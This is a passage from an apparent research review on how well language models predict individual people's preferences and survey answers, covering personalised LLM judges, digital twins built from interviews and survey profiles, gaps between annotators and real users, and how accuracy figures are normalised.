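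The same confidence cut-off kept very different shares of cases depending on the model and task. On the survey questions, about 97% of GPT-3.5's judgments were high-confidence, and these were slightly less accurate than the rest. Command R+ made high-confidence judgments in only two of 3,015 cases. On the Reddit texts, about half of GPT-4's judgments met the cut-off, and they were no more accurate than the rest.

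On PRISM, GPT-4 seems to have been confident that one reply was better, rather than that a particular participant would prefer it. When the researchers reduced the PRISM profiles to religion alone, the number of confident verdicts fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those 92 were right. The same cut to the survey profiles reduced the number from 480 to 10, as it should if confidence depends on the profile. The prompt had reserved certainties above 80 for direct and explicit evidence in the profile, but a participant's religion is rarely direct evidence about which of two chatbot replies they preferred.

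On data like PRISM's, an evaluator who keeps only the confident verdicts mostly keeps pairs on which nearly everyone agrees and discards the pairs on which people differ, which are the ones that need a proxy judge. Even the 80% on survey questions is hard to interpret without knowing how a generic baseline would have done on the same 480 cases.

Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 surpassed the crowd workers on high-certainty cases, but the evidence is too thin to say which was better. GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases (79.2%) and the workers in 30 of 42 (71.4%). Given sampling error alone, the plausible ranges are roughly 66% to 88% for GPT-4 and 56% to 83% for the workers. The two sets also contain different cases, because GPT-4 and the workers were each scored on the cases where their own certainty was high.

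A more modest use of the filter is to decide when to ask the target person, if they are available. The driver's assistant could act on its confident verdicts and ask the driver about the rest. If it were confident as often as GPT-4 was on the survey questions, it would ask him in roughly five of every six cases.

### When the users judge for themselves

Unlike Dong and colleagues, who relied on existing data, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) worked directly with users in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. They built a personalised deep-research system, an AI tool that searches scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. The system infers a profile of the user from papers they pick and proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a method the user works with. It then writes the report, following the proposals the user accepts.

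Twenty-one computer scientists who already used such tools each brought five papers and three questions. In 90-minute sessions, they judged the statements in their profiles, the proposals, and how the reports carried out those proposals. Of their 1,044 judgments, 73% were favourable. The complaints fell into nine common types. For example, profiles overstated what a user knew, and 44% of the rejected proposals would have narrowed the report too much.

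Balepur and colleagues then asked whether four off-the-shelf language models could have predicted these reactions. For each type of complaint, they combined every output that had drawn it with two outputs the same user had liked, one random and one in a very similar style. The models saw the same material as the user, along with a definition of the complaint and six worked examples. Always answering "satisfied" would be right two times in three, and no model did significantly better than that on any type of complaint. Giving the models fewer examples, or asking only whether the user would be satisfied, made no real difference.

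The test was demanding, partly because of the similar-style outputs, and it was also small. With 50 cases of one type, a model would have to get more than 80% right before the statistical test could distinguish it from a judge that always answered "satisfied", so the test could have missed a model with modest skill. Balepur and colleagues accept that another prompt, or a model trained on users' reactions, might work better.

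Any judge with the same information would have failed to predict some of the reactions. Users rejected statements that were true of their papers but concerned things they didn't care about. They also rejected proposals because they doubted that the system could carry them out, and five papers contain no evidence of how much someone trusts new software.

### Real conversations, borrowed raters

When users haven't written their own profiles, an assistant may compile them from past conversations and then have to decide which facts matter for a new request. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examined both steps, along with the final judgment of the reply. It used data from 47 people in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Those people took no part in the study, and three paid raters provided all the human labels on their behalf.

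The first step, in which Llama-3.3-70B listed facts about each user, introduced errors. Raters found problems with 22% more of the facts when the conversations were real than when they came from synthetic datasets. Across both kinds of conversation, over half of the doubtful facts were generalisations from slight evidence, such as "is learning French" from one request for a translation. Others wrongly treated details of a task as facts about the user. For example, the model listed five years of marketing experience for a user because of a cover letter written for a fictional applicant.

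Next, the raters and five models judged whether each of 3,969 facts should influence the reply to a particular request. The raters answered yes about 20% of the time, and the models 40% to 60%. Only a third of the facts that GPT-5.4 selected were also selected by most raters. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, selected the fact that a user was "a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After Zhang and colleagues trained that model on the raters' decisions, the proportion of its selections that matched the raters' rose from 27% to 61%.

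The models agreed with each other (average kappa 0.60) more than the raters did (0.43), and much more than the models agreed with the raters (0.30). An evaluator who took agreement among all five models as confirmation would have been misled. The models also had trouble ignoring irrelevant facts in a profile, which complicates the explanation that they misjudge preferences because profiles contain too little information. A longer profile adds irrelevant facts as well as relevant ones.

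In the last step, the five models wrote personalised replies using only facts that the raters considered relevant. Raters and models then compared each reply with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference and higher numbers favour the personalised reply. The raters found 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the raters' average |
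|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every model overrated personalisation. Llama-3.3-70B overrated it the most, but its ratings also correlated most closely with the raters'. Similarly, the Karachi actors ranked trainees well but marked them too generously.

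These correlations look low partly because the raters disagreed among themselves. Their ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.33. By the reliability formula for averages, a perfect judge of the raters' common view would correlate with their average rating at about 0.77, and the best model reached half of that. A typical rater would correlate with the average of the other two at about 0.40. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were therefore nearly as good as one more rater at predicting what raters think, but this is little evidence of how well they predict what the WildChat users themselves would prefer.

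Part of the overrating came from replies with phrases that pointed out their personalisation, such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Several of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated such replies higher. The phrases made little difference to the human raters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated these replies 0.39 points lower. Across the five models, those that used such phrases more often in their own replies also rewarded them more as judges.

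### Pairs written to a user's criteria

Obvious differences in quality inflated the PRISM scores, so one remedy is to write pairs of equally good answers that differ only in how well they suit one person. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this with 2,830 questions from a public dataset. Each question came with the user's earlier posts and a rubric, a short list of what that user needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. A judge is correct if it picks the answer that follows the rubric.

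Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 75.5% on society and culture and 72.4% on arts and entertainment. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 65% and 74%. In the main test, the judges saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user. The 75.94% is therefore a high generic baseline, not the limit of these models' ability to judge for a particular person.

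A model that knows nothing about the user can still be right three times in four. One reason, which Ma and colleagues point out, is that personal criteria overlap with common sense. In one case, a user with a problem at work needed advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would consider good advice for anyone in that position. The answers also differed slightly in general quality. Five annotators rated the rubric-following answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness in the three subject areas, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55. The answers differed in style too. A simple classifier that saw only how often each answer used 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time after training on similar pairs.

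When Ma and colleagues added ten of the user's earlier posts to the prompt, the judges' accuracy fell. They attribute this to training, since most of the judges had learned to score answers without user history. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the no-profile level, when a separately trained model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria. They also fine-tuned several judges with and without profiles. Profiles helped in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 7.4 points, with the larger of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B, but often hurt with the smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B.

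Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when it received the actual rubric, so applying a person's criteria was easy for it and the hard part was working them out from old posts. But no user chose between the answers. The labels rest on the assumption that people prefer the answer that meets the needs they described, and what people say they want can differ from what they choose. The driver's rubric would include "short", and the benchmark would mark a judge wrong for predicting that he would take the longer necklace answer.

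### Where 90% agreement comes from

Some papers report that model judges of personalisation agree with humans about 90% of the time, compared with the usual 60% to 75% when users supply the labels. The humans in the papers reporting 90% are usually annotators who check whether a reply fits a written description.

Ma and colleagues report one of the highest rates of agreement between a model and human annotators. To score new answers automatically, they gave Qwen2.5-32B the rubrics and compared its preferences with the annotators'. The model and the annotators agreed on 97.5% of pairs. Both had the user's criteria, so the result shows that the model can apply a checklist as a careful reader would.

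Balepur and colleagues ran a similar check before their interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge for invented users, preferred personalised proposals to generic ones more than 91% of the time. One of the researchers judged a sample without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with 93.3% of them. But when five real users tried an early version of the system, they liked personalised and generic proposals about equally, at around 60%. The judge and the researcher could both see which proposals matched the profile, but that didn't show whether the user wanted proposals that matched it.

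Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, also report that human ratings agreed closely with scores from GPT-OSS-120B, which judged replies with a profile in its prompt. They trained smaller models on a larger model's guesses about what people with certain profiles would like. This improved predictions of which books and films real people liked, but not of which replies PRISM participants preferred. Li and colleagues attribute this to the PRISM format, which forced their free-text profiles into a few categories.

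After reading in the driver's profile that an AI should answer and then stop, both an annotator and a competent model will mark the short answer about the necklace as the better fit. They will agree on nearly every case like this, including those where the driver would have chosen the long answer.

### How far annotators are from users

Agreeing with annotators would be good enough if annotators reliably knew what users wanted. Chu, Ai and colleagues tested whether they do in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2024). In the study, 51 people in China brought their own questions to a search assistant, played by a human using ordinary search engines. After each of 1,131 conversations, the user rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Three annotators then read the conversation and rated it too, having been told to put themselves in the user's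 place as far as possible.

When all three annotators gave the same rating, the user's rating matched theirs in 62% of conversations. When two annotators agreed and one differed, the user's rating matched the majority's 48% of the time, the dissenter's 37% of the time and neither 15% of the time.

Much of this disagreement was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". If those two ratings count as one and the three lower ratings as another, users agreed with a unanimous panel 91% of the time. When the panel split, users sided with the lone dissenter in 36% of conversations. Taking a majority vote, the usual way to clean up annotations, would have replaced the user's view with its opposite in those conversations.

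Chu and colleagues also had the annotators reconsider their ratings and then discuss the remaining differences. Their agreement on the original five-point scale, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, rose from below zero to 0.96. The users did not take part in the discussion, so the annotators could influence only one another. Reporting only the final 0.96 would make the labels seem excellent.

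*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in conversations with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Users rated how much they liked each conversation and how closely the chatbot's style resembled their own. For 96 of the conversations, three other people answered the same questions as if they were the user. They agreed little with each other on any question (Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, stayed below 0.25).

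Users who felt that the chatbot talked like them tended to like the conversation, with correlations of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. The outsiders' ratings of similarity were only weakly related to how much the user liked the conversation, and had no clear relation to the similarity the user felt. In one conversation, about moving house, the user gave the lowest possible score for both liking and similarity, while the outsiders' averages were 3.67 out of 5 for both.

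These gaps limit what a model's agreement with annotators can show. The crowd workers who read survey profiles for Dong and colleagues were right about 190 of 300 respondents. A model that always agreed with the workers would repeat all 110 of their mistakes and be right about 63.3% of the respondents. A model that agreed with them 90% of the time could be right about anywhere from 53% to 73%, depending on which of their answers it disagreed with.

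## How much the model needs to know about the person

Dong and colleagues blamed their models' poor predictions on profiles that contained too little information. One way to check that explanation is to give the same model several profiles of each person and see which produces the best predictions. Park, Zou and colleagues did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in November 2026 they published a new analysis of the same people with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

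### Two hours with an AI interviewer

Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, an existing study of life in the United States. The script's 99 questions start with the participant's life story and go on to family, work, health, money, politics and race. After each reply, GPT-4o decided whether to move on or ask more. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it might ask about favourite trails. It asked roughly 82 follow-up questions per interview, and the average participant spoke 6,491 words. Park and colleagues used other researchers' script so that they could not tailor the interview to their own tests, even by accident.

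Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and completed a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, from which Park and colleagues calculated test-retest agreement.

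To predict someone's answers, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into the prompt, told the model to answer exactly as that person would, and added up to four questions. They repeated the predictions with four other profiles in place of the transcript. The first held five demographic facts (age, gender, race, party and political ideology), the second was a short paragraph participants had written about themselves, the third held their other survey answers, and the fourth combined those survey answers with the interview. The survey profiles never included the answer the model had to predict.

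| Information about the person | GSS answers predicted correctly | Correlation across personality traits | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common or average answer for everyone) | 59.3% | | 0.28 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
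| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the GSS, predictions from demographic facts scored about one point higher than giving everyone the most popular answer. Predictions from the self-written paragraph, the profile most like the retired driver's page, scored less than half a point higher than that baseline. The paragraph predicted people's circumstances and behaviour better than the demographic facts did, but it predicted their political attitudes less well, probably because the demographic facts included party and ideology.

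Interviews and survey answers each added about nine points to the demographic score. The interview was better for questions about background, work, religion and well-being, while the survey answers were better for civil liberties, gender and family, and confidence in institutions. Using both was better in every section of the GSS.

The personality correlations in the table are calculated across each person's five traits, which makes them look high. When the model had only demographic facts, its predicted scores were off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as giving everyone the average. When it had the interview, its predictions correlated with people's actual scores at 0.56 across people, compared with 0.86 between two sets of scores when people took the questionnaire twice.

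A fuller profile raised scores more than a better model did. Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher than GPT-4o on the GSS with every kind of profile, but going from demographic facts to an interview plus survey raised either model's score by about 12 points. GPT-4o with an interview (65.6%) scored higher than Opus 5.5 with demographic facts (60.4%).

Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, which sells synthetic respondents, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the analysis afterwards.

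### What "85% as accurate" means

The best-known result from 2024 is that GPT-4o, given the interviews, predicted GSS answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own. This is a normalised accuracy, the model's score divided by retest agreement:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85

It would be easy to read this as 85% of the way from knowing nothing to knowing the person as well as a retest does. But the scale doesn't start at zero. If random guessing is right 27% of the time, a program that guesses already scores 27 ÷ 81.25, or 33%. Subtracting chance from both numbers fixes the starting point:

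(68.85 − 27) ÷ (81.25 − 27) = 0.77

So the interview took the model 77% of the way from guessing to retest agreement. The demographic profile's normalised accuracy was 71%, or about 57.7% of answers correct. Subtracting chance lowers that normalised accuracy to about 57%, so the interview's lead over demographics grows from 14 points to about 20.

The 2026 figures can be measured from the generic baseline, the popular answer, which scored 59.3%, instead of from guessing. Demographic facts covered about 5% of the distance from that baseline to retest agreement, the interview 50%, and the interview and survey together 67%. Dividing each score by retest agreement would instead give 76% for demographics and 92% for the combined profile. Both calculations are correct, but only the first shows how much the profile contributed.

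### Choices with real money

None of the richer profiles reduced the error in the economic games. In one game, participants decided how much of $5 to give to a stranger. In others, they chose how much money to send to someone who might return some of it, how much to return, and how much to put into a shared pot. In the last, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earned $6 if both cooperated and $4 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned $2 and the other earned $8.

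The prisoner's dilemma shows how a profile can improve the picture of a group without improving predictions about its members. In reality, 64% of participants cooperated. With demographic facts, the model predicted cooperation for 98% of them and was wrong about 37% of individuals. With the interview, it predicted cooperation for a much more realistic 75%, but was wrong about 40%. It had correctly predicted that some people would not cooperate, but mostly picked the wrong ones. (The difference between 37% and 40% could be chance.)

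Interviews did help slightly in ranking people. Averaged over the games, the between-person correlation rose from 0.04 with demographic facts to 0.11 with the interview, still far below the retest correlation of 0.44. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act when money or reputation is involved. The transcripts also contained little evidence of how the person would play. Opus 5.5 searched 200 of them and found such evidence in only 5.5% of cases.

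### Less of a stereotype

A model can predict many individuals correctly and still give a distorted picture of the population. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions that earlier researchers had found in simulated respondents.

| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a question's average answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
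| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between real and simulated answer distributions | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Strength of correlations between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variation that a single dimension explains | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Correlation of attitudes with political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
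| Excess of choices that maximise the player's earnings | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The richer profile closed a median of 53.5% of the gap. It didn't completely remove any of the distortions, and it had no effect on the last one, which comes from the economic games.

Another of their checks is more relevant to a proxy judge. They ran the model with no information about the person, then counted how often each simulation agreed with this generic version and how often with the real participant. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the participant only 61% of the time. The simulation given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the participant 73% of the time. A model given only the driver's age, politics and so on would answer mostly as it would for anyone, while a rich profile would at least bring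 its answers closer to his.

### Learning from other people's answers

The best GSS score, 75.2%, came from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the participants, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group. The model received each person's interview and survey answers, and its training data also included other participants' answers to the test questions. Without fine-tuning, it scored 69.0%.

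Training helped much less when the model knew little about the individual. With only demographic facts, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%. Its error in the games was also low, but this was because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. The generic baseline does the same, and it is hard to beat when people's choices are difficult to predict.

Simpler statistical methods can also learn from other people's answers. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method, on demographic facts, personality items and other survey answers, but no interviews. The method scored 72.6%, practically the same as Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers. Trained on 100 people's answers to a question, it scored 66.9%. With 200 people's answers, it scored 69.8%, about as good as Opus 5.5 with the interview alone.

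If a company already has a few hundred customers' answers to a question, it may not need a language model to predict the next customer's. But it has no earlier answers to use when the question is new, as it always is for replies that an assistant has just written.

### Where extra information stops helping

The model lost little accuracy when it saw only a small part of the interview. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript's questions and answers, GSS accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, about 24 minutes of talk, gave 74% of the full interview's gain in accuracy over demographic facts. A bullet-point summary of the whole interview gave 91% of that gain, so the model was relying mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

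Kinzinger and Hartmann found a similar levelling-off with survey answers. They gave three open-weight models 38 background facts about each of 500 people in their German panel, then added 728 other answers in four equal batches. The models predicted the same people's answers to 183 further questions. Average accuracy did not change with the first batch, rose by 4.3 points over the next two, and rose by about one point with the last. The between-person correlation rose by 0.22 in total, with 0.006 of that coming from the last batch.

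Kinzinger and Hartmann had added the answers in order of how much people differed on each question, expecting the most divisive questions to be the most informative. Adding the answers in randomly ordered batches worked just as well. People can differ widely on a question that is irrelevant to the one the model has to answer, and Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest selecting questions by relevance instead, though they did not test this.

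Summarizing a profile in prose can reduce accuracy more than leaving answers out. With all the information included, the German twins were always more accurate when given the original questions and answers than a written summary, by 0.3 to 9.8 points depending on the model and settings. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0% when a summary replaced the survey responses. Summarizing Park and colleagues' interviews lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, perhaps because a rambling conversation contains more that a model doesn't need.

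When a model is given a person's past choices, its predictions can stop improving very early. GPT-4's predictions of cancer patients' choices levelled off after about ten earlier choices. That is much less information than a two-hour interview provides, but each earlier choice had the same form as the one GPT-4 had to predict.

### Whether the test resembled the profile

A profile can seem to predict a person's answers well because it already contains them. Park and colleagues checked for this by comparing every GSS question with every interview question, using GPT-4.1 and human reviewers. They dropped 27 of the 177 GSS questions, including whether people owned their home, because the interview had asked almost the same thing. With those questions left in, Opus 5.5 would have scored 72.4% from the interview instead of 69.4%. On the remaining 150 questions, GPT-4o's well-known score of 85%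 falls to 83%.

A profile can still give answers away after duplicate questions are removed. A participant who told the interviewer "I've been on disability for about 17 years" had more or less answered a GSS question about having a supervisor at work. Opus 5.5 judged that 200 transcripts stated the answer to 10.5% of the remaining questions and at least implied it for 41.4%. For the survey profiles, the figures were 5.5% and 54.8%. A good judge should use this evidence, but its presence means that the results apply best to questions on subjects the profile covers. Where the transcript neither stated nor implied an answer, the interview still beat demographic facts by about five points.

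The German test questions resembled the profile even more closely. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked them at random from the same survey, so a twin might have dozens of someone's answers about employment before it had to predict another one. In one of their setups, twins with the full profile scored 10.8 points higher than twins with an empty one. Peng and colleagues, who tested twins on 19 new studies, found a gain of only 1.4 points. The resemblance between profile and test questions is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the models and questions differed too.

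Toubia and colleagues had built Twin-2K-500, the dataset behind those 19 studies. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds, covering demographics, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. The test questions, which were of a different kind, came from classic experiments on errors of judgment and from a shopping task in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. A fourth round repeated these test questions to measure how consistently people answered them.

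Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini all of each person's other answers, and it predicted the remaining ones with 71.7% accuracy. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time. The model's accuracy was therefore 88% of the retest figure, slightly higher than Park and colleagues' famous result. But random answers scored 59.2% on these questions, so the model covered only 56% of the distance from chance to the retest. Toubia and colleagues did not compare it with a generic baseline that uses no information about the individual, and the gain over such a baseline would probably have been smaller.

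*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain and tested the model on retirement saving questions that were not in their profiles. Each profile contained either seven demographic facts or those facts plus the rest of the person's answers to a European survey on ageing, about 175 items in total. With demographic facts alone, the model's answers clustered around the average. It also got too many financial knowledge questions right and said "don't know" too rarely. The longer profiles reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them.

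They then tried to reproduce an older American finding about why people save. People who look further ahead, tolerate more financial risk or know more about retirement planning tend to save more, and the effect of each factor depends on the others. They built profiles from the GSS and asked the original study's questions. Simulations based on demographic facts reproduced the three separate effects, but only those based on survey answers reproduced how the effects combine. Even then, some effects had the wrong size or direction. The results are encouraging for using a profile on new questions in a related field, but they compare patterns across people, so they can't show whether the model was right about any particular saver.

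In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 816 people's answers to a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and had them fill in nine other psychological scales as those people. The relationships between scales in the simulated answers closely matched those in the real answers, with an R² above 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. A model could score well on this measure by reproducing general patterns, such as that anxious people tend to have low self-esteem, and still be badly wrong about how anxious or self-assured each of the 816 people was.

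In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) had GPT-4o simulate 177 individuals on 91 psychological measures, using either demographic facts alone or demographic facts plus Big Five scores. With demographics alone, the simulated people were too alike. Adding the scores made them differ much more, but only modestly improved predictions of who would score higher than whom. Greater variety doesn't help a proxy judge if the differences are assigned to the wrong people.

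### What a profile costs

| Profile | What it takes to collect |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | Little or nothing, since recruitment firms usually have them |
| Self-written paragraph | A short piece of writing from each person |
| Survey answers | $37 and about 145 minutes per person for Twin-2K-500, including the repeat round |
| Interview | About two hours; Park and colleagues paid $60, which also covered the first round of tests |
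| Past behaviour | No new questions if a company already holds the records, but it needs permission to use them |
| Other people's answers | Perhaps 200 people or more, all answering the question that the model has to predict |

Running the model is cheap by comparison. At list prices, Opus 5.5 cost $0.72 per participant to answer all 244 questions using the interview, or about a third of a cent per question. Using survey profiles cost more, $3.04 per participant, because the researchers had to remove different answers from the prompt for different questions, so they could not reuse the same text.

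Asking the person isn't expensive either. Park and colleagues paid participants $30 for the second round, in which each gave 258 answers, or about 12 cents per answer. At that rate, the $60 they paid for the first round, including the interview, would have bought more than 500 of the person's own answers, instead of predictions that are wrong about three times in ten. An interview makes financial sense if you have many hundreds of questions about someone, or if they won't be available to answer them.

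The information also has to be relevant to the questions the model will answer. Park and colleagues give the example of an interview about fashion, which would be a waste of money if the questions were about exercise. None of these studies asked which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, so they don't show how much the driver's life story would help with the necklace. Asking him a few questions about how he likes his answers would take five minutes and seems a better place to start.

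## Where model predictions depart from real people

Claude Opus 5.5 predicted survey answers nine points more accurately when given a two-hour interview with the person than when given a handful of demographic facts. In another large test, Peng and colleagues found that answers to more than 500 earlier questions raised accuracy by only 0.2 points over demographic facts, too little to distinguish from zero. They also documented how the predictions went wrong.

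### Nineteen new studies

In spring 2025, Peng and colleagues invited members of the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies came from researchers in different fields and covered subjects ranging from hiring algorithms and online privacy to luxury goods, political donations and misinformation. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how likely someone was to apply for a job or share an article. Each person's digital twin then answered the same questions under the same experimental conditions. For each twin, the team prompted GPT-4.1 to answer as the person in the profile and to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

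| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Between-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The correlation without a profile is above zero because some people saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

On a 7-point scale, these accuracies correspond to an average error of about 1.5 points with the full profile and 1.6 with no profile. The twins' average answer also differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

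Correlations were higher for personality, cognitive skills and dealings with technology than for politics, questions with a socially desirable answer, and judgments of whether something is good or bad. A proxy judge mostly has to predict judgments of that last kind. In the study most like the necklace question, people's ratings of the creativity of ideas had no significant correlation with their twins' ratings.

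### Better rankings, equally large errors

The full profile improved the correlation much more than the accuracy. In the earlier example, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, and their twins answer 3 and 5. Peng and colleagues point out that the model might predict 3 for both people if it had only their demographics. All four predictions are one point off, but only those based on full profiles rank the two people correctly.

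A weak correlation also limits how far accuracy can improve. Measure ratings in standard deviations, and suppose the predictions have the right average. If r is the between-person correlation and s is the spread of the predictions relative to the real spread, the average squared error is

1 + s² − 2rs

Predicting the average for everyone makes s zero and the error 1. With a correlation of 0.20, the error is lowest, at 0.96, when s is also 0.20, so a judge with this correlation can beat the average by at most 4%. If its predictions varied as much as real people's answers, s would be 1 and the error would rise to 1.60, much worse than predicting the average.

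### Too little variation between people

Peng and colleagues describe five errors, the first of which is that twins resemble each other too much. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The answers of twins with full profiles were also closer to those the model gave without a profile (an average distance of 0.175, where 1 is the whole scale) than to the real people's answers (0.252). This is probably because the model's general expectations outweigh the information in the profile.

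Peng and colleagues suggest that better twins should match the spread of human answers. That suits a simulated survey, but by the formula above it would make a proxy judge worse unless the correlation rose too. When a profile has little information relevant to a question, a good judge should predict something close to the average answer. The comparison of distances is also slightly unfair to the twins, because real answers contain slips that nobody could predict.

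Low variation becomes a problem when it hides a lack of information about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality from people's own writing. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own generic answer, and could have a low average error without reflecting anything specific to the person. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only in some cases.

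In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict Dutch panel members' later survey answers from their earlier ones. The predictions were worst for questions on which people differed widely and for people with rare patterns of answers. They were best for questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns, so if the retired driver has typical tastes, a model may predict him well without knowing much about him.

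### Reliance on demographics

Twins with full profiles gave answers closer to those of twins with only demographic facts (0.132) than to the real people's answers. Peng and colleagues call this stereotyping. In their study of fees and surcharges, for example, the twins of liberal participants supported price regulation more strongly than the participants did. Adding the rest of the profile still raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197.

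Park and colleagues tested whether their simulations agreed more with the real person or with a prediction from demographics. When the profile was a short paragraph the person had written, the simulations agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. When the profile was an interview and survey answers, they agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points. A rich profile can therefore reverse this error, at least on the survey questions they used.

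In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (July 2026) measured how badly models predict people's survey answers from demographics alone. They used ten GSS questions, on subjects such as abortion, gun permits and trust, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. For about 100 respondents per question, each model either chose one answer or gave a probability for every option.

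Chen and colleagues compared the language models with four statistical baselines fitted to other respondents' answers. The simplest always gave the most common answer to the question. A lookup table gave the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The other two were logistic regression and a random forest. On the American questions, logistic regression was right 62.2% of the time. The lookup table scored 58.9%, which was also the best language model score, from Sonnet 4.6. On the international questions, the lookup table scored 38.8% and the best language model 27.7%.

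The international gap looks larger than it is because many of those questions use a scale from 1 to 10, and a close answer counts as wrong. When Haiku 4.5 had to choose one answer, it matched only 17.0% of responses exactly. Its average error was 1.86 scale points, about a tenth of a point worse than the lookup table's 1.74.

The baselines had the advantage of learning from many other people's answers to the same questions. No such answers exist for a reply a chatbot has just written.

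The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers comes from group membership:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% of the real variation and 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

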